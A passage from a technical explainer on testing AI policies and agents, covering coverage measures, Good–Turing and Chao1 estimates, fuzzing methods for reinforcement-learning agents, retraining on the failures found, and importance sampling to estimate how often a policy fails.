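where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t variables out of k. For 15 variables at five levels, there are 105 × 25 = 2,625 pairs of values. Each start state contains 105 pairs, so at least 25 are necessary, and a known construction covers all the pairs with 45. The method will find a failure that occurs whenever two variables have particular values. It can easily miss one that requires three, since those 45 start states contain at most 36 per cent of the 56,875 possible triples. It also tests only the five chosen levels, not the values between them.

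Researchers on automated driving sometimes count complete combinations instead. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) classifies traffic situations by n yes-or-no features, such as whether there are pedestrians or oncoming traffic, which gives up to 2^n classes of scenario. Three features give up to eight classes, so a database of test drives that contains only one of the eight has a coverage of 12.5 per cent. Counted in pairs of feature values, the same drives would cover 3 out of 12, or 25 per cent. The method arranges the features in a tree so that it can leave out impossible combinations, such as overtaking on a single-lane road.

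### Estimating the probability not yet seen

A tester who draws start states at random can estimate how much of the probability they have missed without knowing the start distribution. The tester sorts the start states into categories and counts those that occurred exactly once. If there are f₁ of them in n episodes, the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all unseen categories is

f₁ / n.

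This works because each episode in the sample can be treated as if it were new and compared with the others. Its category is missing from the others only if that category occurred once in the sample. The share of such episodes, f₁/n, therefore estimates how often a new episode would bring a new category. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented such estimators while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher.

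Suppose a tester runs a robot from 200 random arrangements of objects and sorts them into 30 types of layout, 12 of which occur exactly once. The estimate is 12/200, so about 6 per cent of future start states would belong to a type the test has not included. If six other types occur exactly twice, a common approximation gives a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

The estimate depends on how the tester defines the categories. If the only categories are "target on the left" and "target on the right", both will almost certainly occur many times, and the estimate is zero. If every different set of coordinates is a category, all 200 occur once and the estimate is 100 per cent. Neither figure gives any information about the robot. The categories have to be fine enough to separate start states that the policy handles differently, but coarse enough to recur. The tester should also fix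 them before looking at the results, so as not to choose them for the favourable estimate they give.

Software testers use the estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which is running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's search for new species, with parts of the program in place of species. If a week of fuzzing has found no bugs, the chance that the next input reaches something new serves as an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a bug.

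This limit isn't safe for learned policies, because a policy can fail in a category where it has already succeeded. The robot might manage a layout once and then fail when the objects are 2 cm further apart. The exact binomial limit doesn't depend on the categories. If all 200 episodes in the robot example were successes, the failure rate would be below 1.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The Good–Turing figure of 6 per cent is the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of start state, not the chance of failure.

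Another complication is that the ordinary formula can give estimated probabilities above 1 when an episode belongs to many categories at once, as Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. A start state has one layout, but a program run executes many pieces of code, and an agent passes through many states. In their invented example, the first run of a program executes 23 pieces of code, each seen once, so the estimated probability is 23/1 = 23. The estimate falls to 0.04 after 99 runs, but the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of the program and raises the number of pieces seen once from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate jumps to 10.21.

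Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen in no other run. After 100 runs, there are three such runs, so the estimate is 3/100. The estimate can't exceed 1, and a single unusual run can't raise it by much. On eight real programs, its typical error was one-fifth that of the ordinary formula. A tester would need the same correction for an agent's episodes if they counted the states visited along the way instead of the start states.

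Both formulas assume that every episode is an independent draw from one distribution, but many fuzzers choose new inputs based on what earlier ones reached. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that the remaining risk can't be estimated directly in that case, and finds systematic errors in the estimators designed for purely random inputs. For the same reason, a tester who searches for unusual start states can't use f₁/n from that search to estimate what the agent will meet in use.

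### Coverage of driving scenarios

Automated driving has the largest collections of start situations, usually recorded on real roads. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) separately measures whether a database covers the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to work and whether it includes the important situations present in the recordings. A single percentage could hide a gap in either. The paper tests its measures on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, all from the HighD dataset, and reaches full coverage under certain conditions. It leaves the completeness of the recordings to future work, so a score of 100 per cent does not rule out situations that the cameras never captured.

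*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) addresses that gap with the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to collect every type of coupon. The method calculates how many scenarios a dataset must have to include, at a chosen confidence level, every category that occurs more often than a chosen frequency.

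In a simplified version of the calculation, at most 100 categories can each have a probability of 1 per cent or more. By the union bound, a random sample of 757 scenarios includes all of them with 95 per cent confidence, whereas 299 are enough for a single category chosen in advance. The tester can use this calculation to choose a sample size before collecting data, while Good–Turing uses the data to estimate how much the sample has missed. Neither method can reveal a rare but dangerous category.

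### Start states that are solvable, hard and diverse

Developers can also choose start states by how a group of policies behaves from them. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) wanted tests that would be useful for any policy in a given game, including policies not yet trained. They used simplified versions of the Atari games Asterix, Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In each game they trained more than 100 policies, then used one group of strong policies to select start states and a separate group of 20 strong policies to evaluate the selection.

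Each candidate is a game state plus a number that fixes all later chance events. Usually 15 policies play from it, and a policy fails if its game ends within ten steps. If every policy fails, the candidate's difficulty is set to zero, because survival may be impossible. Otherwise its difficulty is the share of policies that fail, so with 15 policies the hardest candidates are those that only one policy survives.

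To keep the selection diverse, the method sorts candidate start states into a two-dimensional table. One dimension is how much the policies' observations differ after the policies start from the same state. The other is how confident the policies are in their choice of action in that state. Each cell keeps only its hardest candidate, so that hard but similar start states don't fill the test.

Requiring that at least one policy succeed from each start state removes many candidates. When a search tool collected start states from which the best policy failed, at least one other policy survived from 89 per cent of them in Seaquest but only 38 per cent in Space Invaders. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the rest are unsolvable. A failure by all the policies doesn't prove this, since a better policy might survive. Nor does surviving for ten steps show that a game was worth saving. The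 check still takes much less effort than working out from a game's rules whether a state is solvable.

As in pole balancing, start states where one policy fails can be easy for others. When start states were collected from one policy's failures, only about a quarter of the evaluation policies failed from them in Breakout, compared with about 88 per cent in Space Invaders. Selecting start states with 15 policies raised the failure rate in all four games, by between 5 and 17 percentage points when the candidates came from the search tool. Each additional policy made the tests harder by a smaller amount but took the same amount of computing.

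To measure diversity, Betten and colleagues compared their method with simply keeping the 2,500 hardest candidates. They then counted the different observations that the evaluation policies met, per start state:

| Game | 2,500 hardest | One per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.7 |

In Space Invaders, the hardest candidates were evidently near-copies of each other or led to very short games. In Breakout, coverage fell slightly with the table of cells. Breakout has only three actions and no chance events, which may limit how diverse its start states can be, or the two chosen dimensions may not suit it.

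These counts include what happened after the start, so they measure behaviour as well as the spread of the start states. If policies survive longer from one set of start states, they will usually encounter more, even if the starts are no more varied. The distribution of successes across policies gives separate evidence of diversity. In Asterix, the 2,500 hardest start states were mostly situations that suited a single evaluation policy, which accounted for 91 per cent of all successes on them. Successes on the diverse set were spread almost evenly across the policies.

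The failure rate on such a test doesn't estimate true performance, because the method deliberately picks hard start states. Developers can use the test to find out early which common weaknesses a new policy shares. Wider coverage doesn't guarantee finding more failures, and there is evidence that a search guided by coverage can find fewer.

### Coverage formulas for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can start from any combination of instructions, files, web pages and earlier conversation, so its start states have no natural axes for a grid. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five coverage measures for such agents, each between 0 and 1. They are based on the tools the agent used, the sequences of actions it took, the states it visited, the extreme inputs it gave to its tools, and the language models on which the tester ran it.

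Tool coverage is a simple fraction. If an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three, coverage is 0.3. States have no obvious total to divide by, so AgentAssay first merges similar states into abstract ones and then calculates

state coverage = 1 − e^(−k/λ),

where k is the number of different abstract states that the tests visited. The constant λ is the number that the tester expects for this kind of agent, and Bhardwaj proposes to set it from experience.

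The coverage figure depends heavily on λ. For a test that visited 50 states, coverage is 86 per cent if λ is 25, 63 per cent if λ is 50, and 22 per cent if λ is 200. The figure can mislead even when λ is correct. If an agent has 50 possible states and the tests visit all of them, the formula gives 63 per cent instead of 100. Coverage depends just as much on how the tester merges states, because a state includes a summary of the recent conversation. If small differences in wording produce new states, repeating one task will raise the coverage.

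A developer can use the formula to compare two sets of tests for the same agent, as long as λ and the rule for merging states stay the same. The percentage has no meaning on its own, and it describes the states the agent visited, not the start states the tester tried. AgentAssay combines the five measures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so an arbitrary λ also affects the overall figure. In this example, raising λ from 25 to 200 lowers that figure by 24 per cent.

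Path coverage, the measure for sequences of actions, estimates its total from the data. It uses the Chao1 estimator from ecology:

estimated number of paths = d + f₁² / (2f₂),

where d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ the number seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Suppose 200 runs follow 30 different paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice. The estimated total is 42, so path coverage is 30/42, or 71 per cent. The Good–Turing estimate for the same runs is that the 30 known paths have 94 per cent of the probability. The two figures are compatible, because the missing paths are rare.

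An extra test can lower path coverage. If run 201 follows a new path, the estimated total rises to about 45 and coverage drops to 69 per cent. Bhardwaj notes this effect and expects it to disappear as the number of tests grows. Until then, a developer who must reach a fixed percentage has a reason not to run another test.

These formulas are proposals. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that "no widely accepted adequacy standard exists for agent testing". Developers rely on their own judgement instead. They may test a list of unusual cases, group users' requests and sample from each group, or stop once the failure rate seems acceptable. Huo and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to tell when a set of tests is complete or to compare projects. They want future measures to include the distribution of inputs, the agent's memory and the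 state of its environment, all of which belong to the start state.

### Coverage of the code around a model

Some coverage reports for language-model agents measure how much ordinary program code the tests run. A language model works inside a harness, the software that sends it information, reads its replies and runs the tools it calls. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests in ten widely used open-source agents, concentrating on harness code that depends on the model's replies. On average, the tests ran 44 per cent of that code's lines and 41 per cent of its branches, the alternative routes at each decision. Line coverage ranged from 5 per cent in RD-Agent to 93 per cent in Kimi Code.

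The researchers also inserted small artificial faults into this code, and the existing tests detected only 34 per cent of them on average. This checks the tests more directly than counting lines does, since a test can run a faulty line without detecting the fault. Xiong and colleagues built a tool that writes further tests, and it found 122 real bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

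Low code coverage of the harness is a good reason to test the harness more, but high coverage gives little information about start states, because the same lines of code may run whatever state the agent starts from, as with the learned driving policy. The 500 altered starting points in WorldGUI might add almost nothing to code coverage, yet the agents succeeded much less often from them.

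## Searching for start states that cause failure

Random testing is inefficient for finding rare failures. If a policy fails from one start state in 1,000, a tester needs an average of about 1,000 random episodes to see one failure. A developer who wants many failures, for instance to retrain the policy on them, can use the results of earlier episodes to choose which start states to try next.

### The fuzzing loop

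Most of these searches adapt fuzzing from software testing. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, built a fuzzer for policies that needs only the states and return of each episode and no access to the network's weights. It works as follows:

1. Draw a pool of random start states and run the policy from each.
2. Pick a start state from the pool and mutate it, which means making a small random change.
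3. Run the policy from the mutated start state.
4. If the episode ends in failure, save the start state as a result.
5. If it does not, decide whether to add the mutated start state to the pool. Return to step 2.

Fuzzing papers call the start states in the pool "seeds", which have nothing to do with a simulator's random seed.

The failure test in step 4 depends on the task. It might check whether a car has hit something or a walking robot has fallen over. Pang and colleagues found that inconsistent outputs, which earlier tests of neural networks often looked for, are a poor sign of failure. In a driving simulator, they forced the steering hard to one side in randomly chosen frames. When they altered 1 per cent of decisions, none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision, and when they altered half the decisions, only 11.5 per cent did. They mutate only the start state, because changing the scene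 halfway through an episode could create a sequence of events that would never happen.

### Choosing what to run next

Fuzzers differ mainly in steps 2 and 5. MDPFuzz prefers start states from which a small change has a large effect on the return. It measures this sensitivity as

|R(s) − R(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖,

where R(s) is the return from start state s, and Δ is a small random change of size ‖Δ‖. It adds a mutated start state to the pool if the return was lower than from the original, or if the episode went through an unfamiliar sequence of states. To judge familiarity, it fits one probability model to single states and another to pairs of consecutive states, then calculates

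p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ).

A sequence counts as new if this number is below a threshold, usually 0.01. This part of the rule measures coverage based on behaviour.

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, which measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights. The other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on states already reached in the search, so its errors are large only for unfamiliar states. CureFuzz averages these errors over an episode and favours start states that score high on novelty or seem likely to cause a failure.

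*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) describes three more methods. SeqDivFuzz compares each episode with earlier ones while it is still running and stops it if it looks too similar, which leaves more time for other episodes. QDFuzz, a quality-diversity search, looks for the worst episodes within each of many kinds of behaviour, much as Betten and colleagues kept the hardest start state in each cell of a table. G-Model generates start states with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples step by step. The model is first trained on normal episodes, then rewarded for start states that lead to unfamiliar final states.

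### Whether looking for novelty helps

Pang and colleagues reported that MDPFuzz found more failures when it looked for new state sequences as well as low returns. On ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the version that looked only for low returns ran out of start states after about four hours, while the full version went on to find 37 more failures.

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, could not confirm the advantage. They found serious errors in the original code. In a game where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored a reference to each start state instead of a copy. The stored state changed as the episode ran, so the pool filled with final states, some of which were already failures. After they corrected the errors, the version without novelty found more failures than the full version in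 three of the four original tasks, partly because calculating novelty left less time for running episodes.

They then rewrote both versions, added three tasks and gave each method 5,000 episodes, so speed no longer affected the comparison. The version without the novelty measure found at least as many failures in all seven tasks, including 175 per cent more on ACAS Xu and 33 per cent more in the driving simulator CARLA. They also tried 20 other settings of the novelty measure, and none justified using it.

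Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks, so low returns and sensitivity seem to be useful guides. In the seventh task, a Moon landing, the policy failed from only about 0.5 per cent of start states, and all three methods did equally well. Mazouni and Gotlieb had expected the fuzzers to outperform random testing there too, because the failures were clustered in parts of the start space.

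### Six methods with 12 hours each

Kang and colleagues compared the five methods with random testing on three tasks, running each method five times for 12 hours. In MountainCar, an underpowered car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must cross rough ground for 300 steps without falling. In CARLA, a car must reach its destination within 200 steps without a collision. The agents were fairly reliable, failing from 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of 1,000 random start states. The table gives the average number of failures and the number of episodes run:

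| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 | 8,026 of 444,764 | 157 of 2,377 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 | 11,945 of 359,301 | 291 of 1,909 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 | 7,330 of 131,919 | 195 of 2,175 |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 | 1,050 of 100,906 | 188 of 2,380 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 | 1,000 of 87,379 | 140 of 2,217 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 | 97 of 7,413 | 77 of 2,067 |

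MDPFuzz found the most failures in every task, but its lead over random testing is clear only in BipedalWalker. In MountainCar the difference is 2 per cent, about as large as the variation between repetitions. In CARLA, the standard deviation of MDPFuzz's failure count was 55 per cent of the mean, so five repetitions are too few to be sure that it beats random testing. Kang and colleagues say that they used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication study, but they don't say whether that version still looks for novelty, so its success is not evidence that looking for novelty helps to find failures.

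SeqDivFuzz, which relies most on coverage, found the fewest failures in BipedalWalker and CARLA. Kang and colleagues suggest that reaching new states has little to do with causing failures. In BipedalWalker, however, most of the shortfall came from running few episodes. About 1.3 per cent of SeqDivFuzz's episodes failed, not far below the 1.8 per cent for random testing, but random testing ran 60 times as many. SeqDivFuzz spent much of its time calculating coverage, and it removed start states from its pool so quickly that none were left within eight hours. In CARLA, it ran nearly as many episodes as the other methods but found half as many failures as random testing, so its choice of start states may explain the shortfall there.

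CureFuzz also ran out of start states early. In BipedalWalker, it found exactly 1,000 failures in each of five repetitions, matching the number of start states in its initial pool. This suggests that it dropped each start state after a single failure. If so, the count reflects the size of the pool more than the agent's weaknesses.

### Which failures count

A search for failures can easily drift towards infeasible start states. Kang and colleagues therefore ran a second, independently trained policy from each start state where the tested agent failed, and counted the failure only if the second policy succeeded. For the second policies, they chose the most reliable ones they had. In random tests, those for MountainCar and BipedalWalker never failed, and the one for CARLA failed 2.5 per cent of the time.

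The check removes infeasible start states, but it also removes feasible ones from which both policies fail. In CARLA, if the tested agent also failed from every start state where the second policy failed, the check would discard about a third of the agent's failures from random start states. It could discard a larger share of the failures found by a search, which aims for difficult start states. The counts therefore omit weaknesses that the two policies share, and they most undercount the failures found by methods that reach the hardest start states.

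Pang and colleagues instead restricted the mutations so that success should always be possible. In BipedalWalker, for example, they put flat ground between obstacles, and in CARLA the tested car always started from rest. This method keeps start states from which every existing policy would fail, but it depends on the researchers' judgement of what an ideal policy could do.

Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if their start states or episode paths differ. Their example is a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, perhaps because it misjudged the distance in one case and reacted too slowly in the other. But two such crashes could just as well have the same cause. In a task with continuous variables, nearly every mutated start state is new, so a method can add thousands of failures to its count by making tiny changes to one start state that fails.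 The 11,945 failures in BipedalWalker may therefore come from far fewer faults.

### How varied the failures were

To measure variety, Kang and colleagues sorted the failures into clusters, once by start state and once by the agent's behaviour during the episode. The average numbers of clusters were:

| Method | BipedalWalker, start states | BipedalWalker, behaviour | CARLA, start states | CARLA, behaviour |
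|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

The clustering method compares divisions into two or more groups, so the lowest possible score is 2.0. In MountainCar, every method scored 2.0 for behaviour.

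Varied start states did not reliably produce varied failures. SeqDivFuzz had the most varied start states in BipedalWalker but the least varied behaviour. MDPFuzz found the most failures in CARLA, but they all fell into two clusters of behaviour. Random testing is not designed to produce diversity, yet its behaviour in BipedalWalker was nearly as varied as that of the best method. The clusters seem to reflect real differences, at least in the four BipedalWalker episodes that the researchers examined closely. The robot fell forwards in the two episodes from one cluster and backwards in the two from another.

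Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the failing start states that different methods found. They conclude that the methods explore different regions and recommend combining them, for example using MDPFuzz to find many failures and QDFuzz to find varied ones. The recommendation is sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it, because two methods that search the same region of a continuous space will hardly ever try exactly the same start state. Mazouni and Gotlieb instead plotted the failures in two dimensions. In four of their seven tasks, the failures from random testing and both versions of MDPFuzz were spread out in the same way. In CARLA and the landmark game, random testing found widely scattered failures, while the fuzzers concentrated on particular clusters.

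### Starting from a guess about the hardest cases

Fuzzers guided by the return get little useful information when a policy nearly always succeeds. In pole balancing, for example, every successful episode may earn the same return, however close the pole came to falling. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose using knowledge of the task instead. In their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), the tester first guesses which value of each start variable makes the task hardest. For a pole on a cart, the guesses are the ends of each range, where the pole leans or moves the most. For the car in the valley, the guess is a stationary start near the bottom.

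PRT then spreads start states evenly while trying the suspected values first. Suppose a variable runs from 0 to 1 and the tester has already used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The middle of the widest gap, 0.5, is 0.2 away from its nearest neighbours, but the end of the range at 1 is 0.3 away from 0.7. PRT therefore tries a value near 1 next, and then one near 0.5. Because this rule favours the ends of a range, the tester remaps the values if the hardest case is expected to be in the middle. With several variables, PRT fills in the one with the widest gap first. It then chooses the next variable using only earlier start states with a similar value of the first. PRT does not use the results of earlier episodes.

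Lin and colleagues tested very reliable agents and counted how many episodes each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions:

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in 100,000 random episodes | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
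| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| Diffusion model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed the fewest episodes in three of the four tasks. In Cart Pole, where all successful episodes earned the same return, PRT and random testing both found a failure much sooner than the methods guided by return. In Lunar Lander, some successful episodes from the middle of the start space also had low returns, which drew those methods away from the failures.

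In Mountain Car, start states near the failures gave low returns, which led MDPFuzz to a failure within 96 episodes on average. PRT took longer because the failures were not quite where the researchers had guessed. But the 96 episodes exclude MDPFuzz's preparation, which PRT does not need. For that preparation, Lin and colleagues supplied 2,000 random start states from which the agent had not failed. A tester who ran 2,000 random episodes to collect them would have about a two in three chance of finding a failure in the process.

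The results for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot with 47 start variables, are less certain. PRT's lead over CureFuzz and quality-diversity search was not statistically significant. Random testing was probably unlucky in this task, which made PRT look better by comparison. With 112 failures in 100,000 episodes, random testing should take about 893 episodes on average to find the first failure. PRT needed 41 per cent fewer episodes than that, while Lin and colleagues conclude that it needs at least 50 per cent fewer than random testing.

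A tester's guess about which start states are hardest can also hold for more than one agent. Lin and colleagues trained agents with three different algorithms in each of the three simpler tasks. Whichever algorithm was used, the agents in a task tended to fail from blocks of start states in the expected regions, and from some isolated states elsewhere. These tasks have few variables and an obvious direction in which they get harder, though, so a tester might find it much harder to guess well for a household robot or a computer-use agent.

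On average, MDPFuzz needed more episodes than random testing in three of these four tasks, although the difference in Humanoid was tiny. In Kang and colleagues' study, it found more failures than random testing in all three tasks. The two studies used different agents and different measures. A method that keeps testing around a weak spot after finding it can collect a very large number of failures in 12 hours, but this doesn't help if the test stops at the first failure.

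### Retraining on the failures

Developers can use the failures to improve the policy. Pang and colleagues labelled failing ACAS Xu episodes with the correct actions and trained the networks on these and ordinary episodes. When they ran MDPFuzz again, it found 29 failures, down from 139. The average return from 3,000 random start states barely changed, but the test included only start states from which the original networks succeeded. CureFuzz similarly found 73 per cent fewer failures after retraining, according to He and colleagues.

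In both cases, the search that supplied the failures also judged the repair. Kang and colleagues checked whether the improvement carried over to other searches. They retrained the BipedalWalker agent separately on each method's failures, using 10,000 steps of experience from failed episodes and 90,000 from ordinary ones, with the failed steps weighted ten times as heavily. They then ran all six methods on each retrained agent for another 12 hours. The table shows how the number of failures changed:

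| Source of the failures | Found by the same method | Found by random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | −10.7% |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | +15.1% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +47.8% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% |

Random testing found more failures after three of the six repairs than in the original agent. One of the three was QDFuzz's repair, which was the best when tested with QDFuzz's own search. Random testing is the better measure of true performance because its start states do not depend on what any search found earlier.

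SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest failures, but retraining on its data was the only repair that reduced the number of failures for all six methods, by between 2.0 and 79.5 per cent. Kang and colleagues think the variety of that data helped. Each method supplied the same amount of retraining data, so MDPFuzz gained no advantage from finding thousands of failures. The experiment covers only one task and one way of retraining, which is too little to recommend any particular method for repairs.

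Retraining also caused new failures. The original agent had failed from 16 of 1,000 random start states that the researchers kept for testing. The retrained agents each failed from between 13 and 26 of them, including 9 to 20 from which the original had succeeded. A developer who retests only the repaired start states will miss these new failures, which can occur even when a retrained agent fails less often overall.

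The failures can also be used to train a monitor that warns when an episode is going wrong. Kang and colleagues trained such monitors on BipedalWalker. The monitors classified 93 to 100 per cent of episodes correctly, including failures found by other methods. For failed episodes, the monitors' input was the last 25 steps before the fall, when the robot may already have been toppling, so their high accuracy does not show that a warning would come early enough to help.

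### Estimating how often a policy fails

In CARLA, the same agent failed in about 15 per cent of MDPFuzz's episodes and in 7.2 per cent of episodes from random start states. MDPFuzz's rate was higher because it searches for start states that cause failure. A search's failure rate therefore depends on how well the search finds them, and does not estimate the probability that the agent fails in use.

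Importance sampling, the same reweighting that corrects for a wrong start distribution, can estimate the probability of failure in use. Each failure gets the weight p/q, where p is the probability of its start state in use and q is the probability of that state in the test. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of test episodes.

Suppose a policy fails from one start state in 10,000. A search has shown that the failures come from a region with 0.1 per cent of the start distribution, where the policy fails a tenth of the time. A random test of 1,000 episodes has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure at all. The tester instead draws half of the start states from the suspect region and half from the whole distribution. Start states in the region are now about 500 times as likely as in use, so each failure there has a weight of 1/500. The 1,000 episodes will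 include about 50 such failures, which gives an estimate of

50 × (1/500) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

the correct value. Its standard error is about 14 per cent of the estimate. A purely random test would need about 500,000 episodes to be as precise.

The tester must know both p and q to calculate the weights. A fuzzer's raw failure counts don't include either one, and the fuzzer keeps changing how it chooses start states as it learns. A practical solution is to use the fuzzer only to find suspect regions, then fix q and draw new start states from q.

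A model that predicts failures can also supply q. According to Pang and colleagues, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) collects failures while the agent is still learning and uses them to train a classifier that predicts which start states will cause more. This method assumes that weak agents fail in similar situations to strong ones. Pang and colleagues object that relying on past failures limits its ability to find new kinds. With importance sampling, poor predictions can make the estimate very imprecise, but they don't bias it as long as every start state that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

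For example, suppose the policy in the calculation above also fails from another one in 10,000 start states, all outside the suspect region. The true failure probability is then 0.0002. About 95 per cent of tests will include none of these other failures and give an estimate of around 0.0001, half the true value. Most of the remaining tests will include one, which has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 0.0021, roughly ten times the true value. The average over many tests is correct, but a tester normally runs only one, and its estimate will probably look precise even though it misses half of the failures.

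The upper limit on the probability of missed failures still comes from the 500 or so start states drawn from the whole distribution. If none of them leads to a failure outside the suspect region, the probability of such failures is below about 0.6 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is 60 times the estimate of 0.0001, and the search does not lower it.
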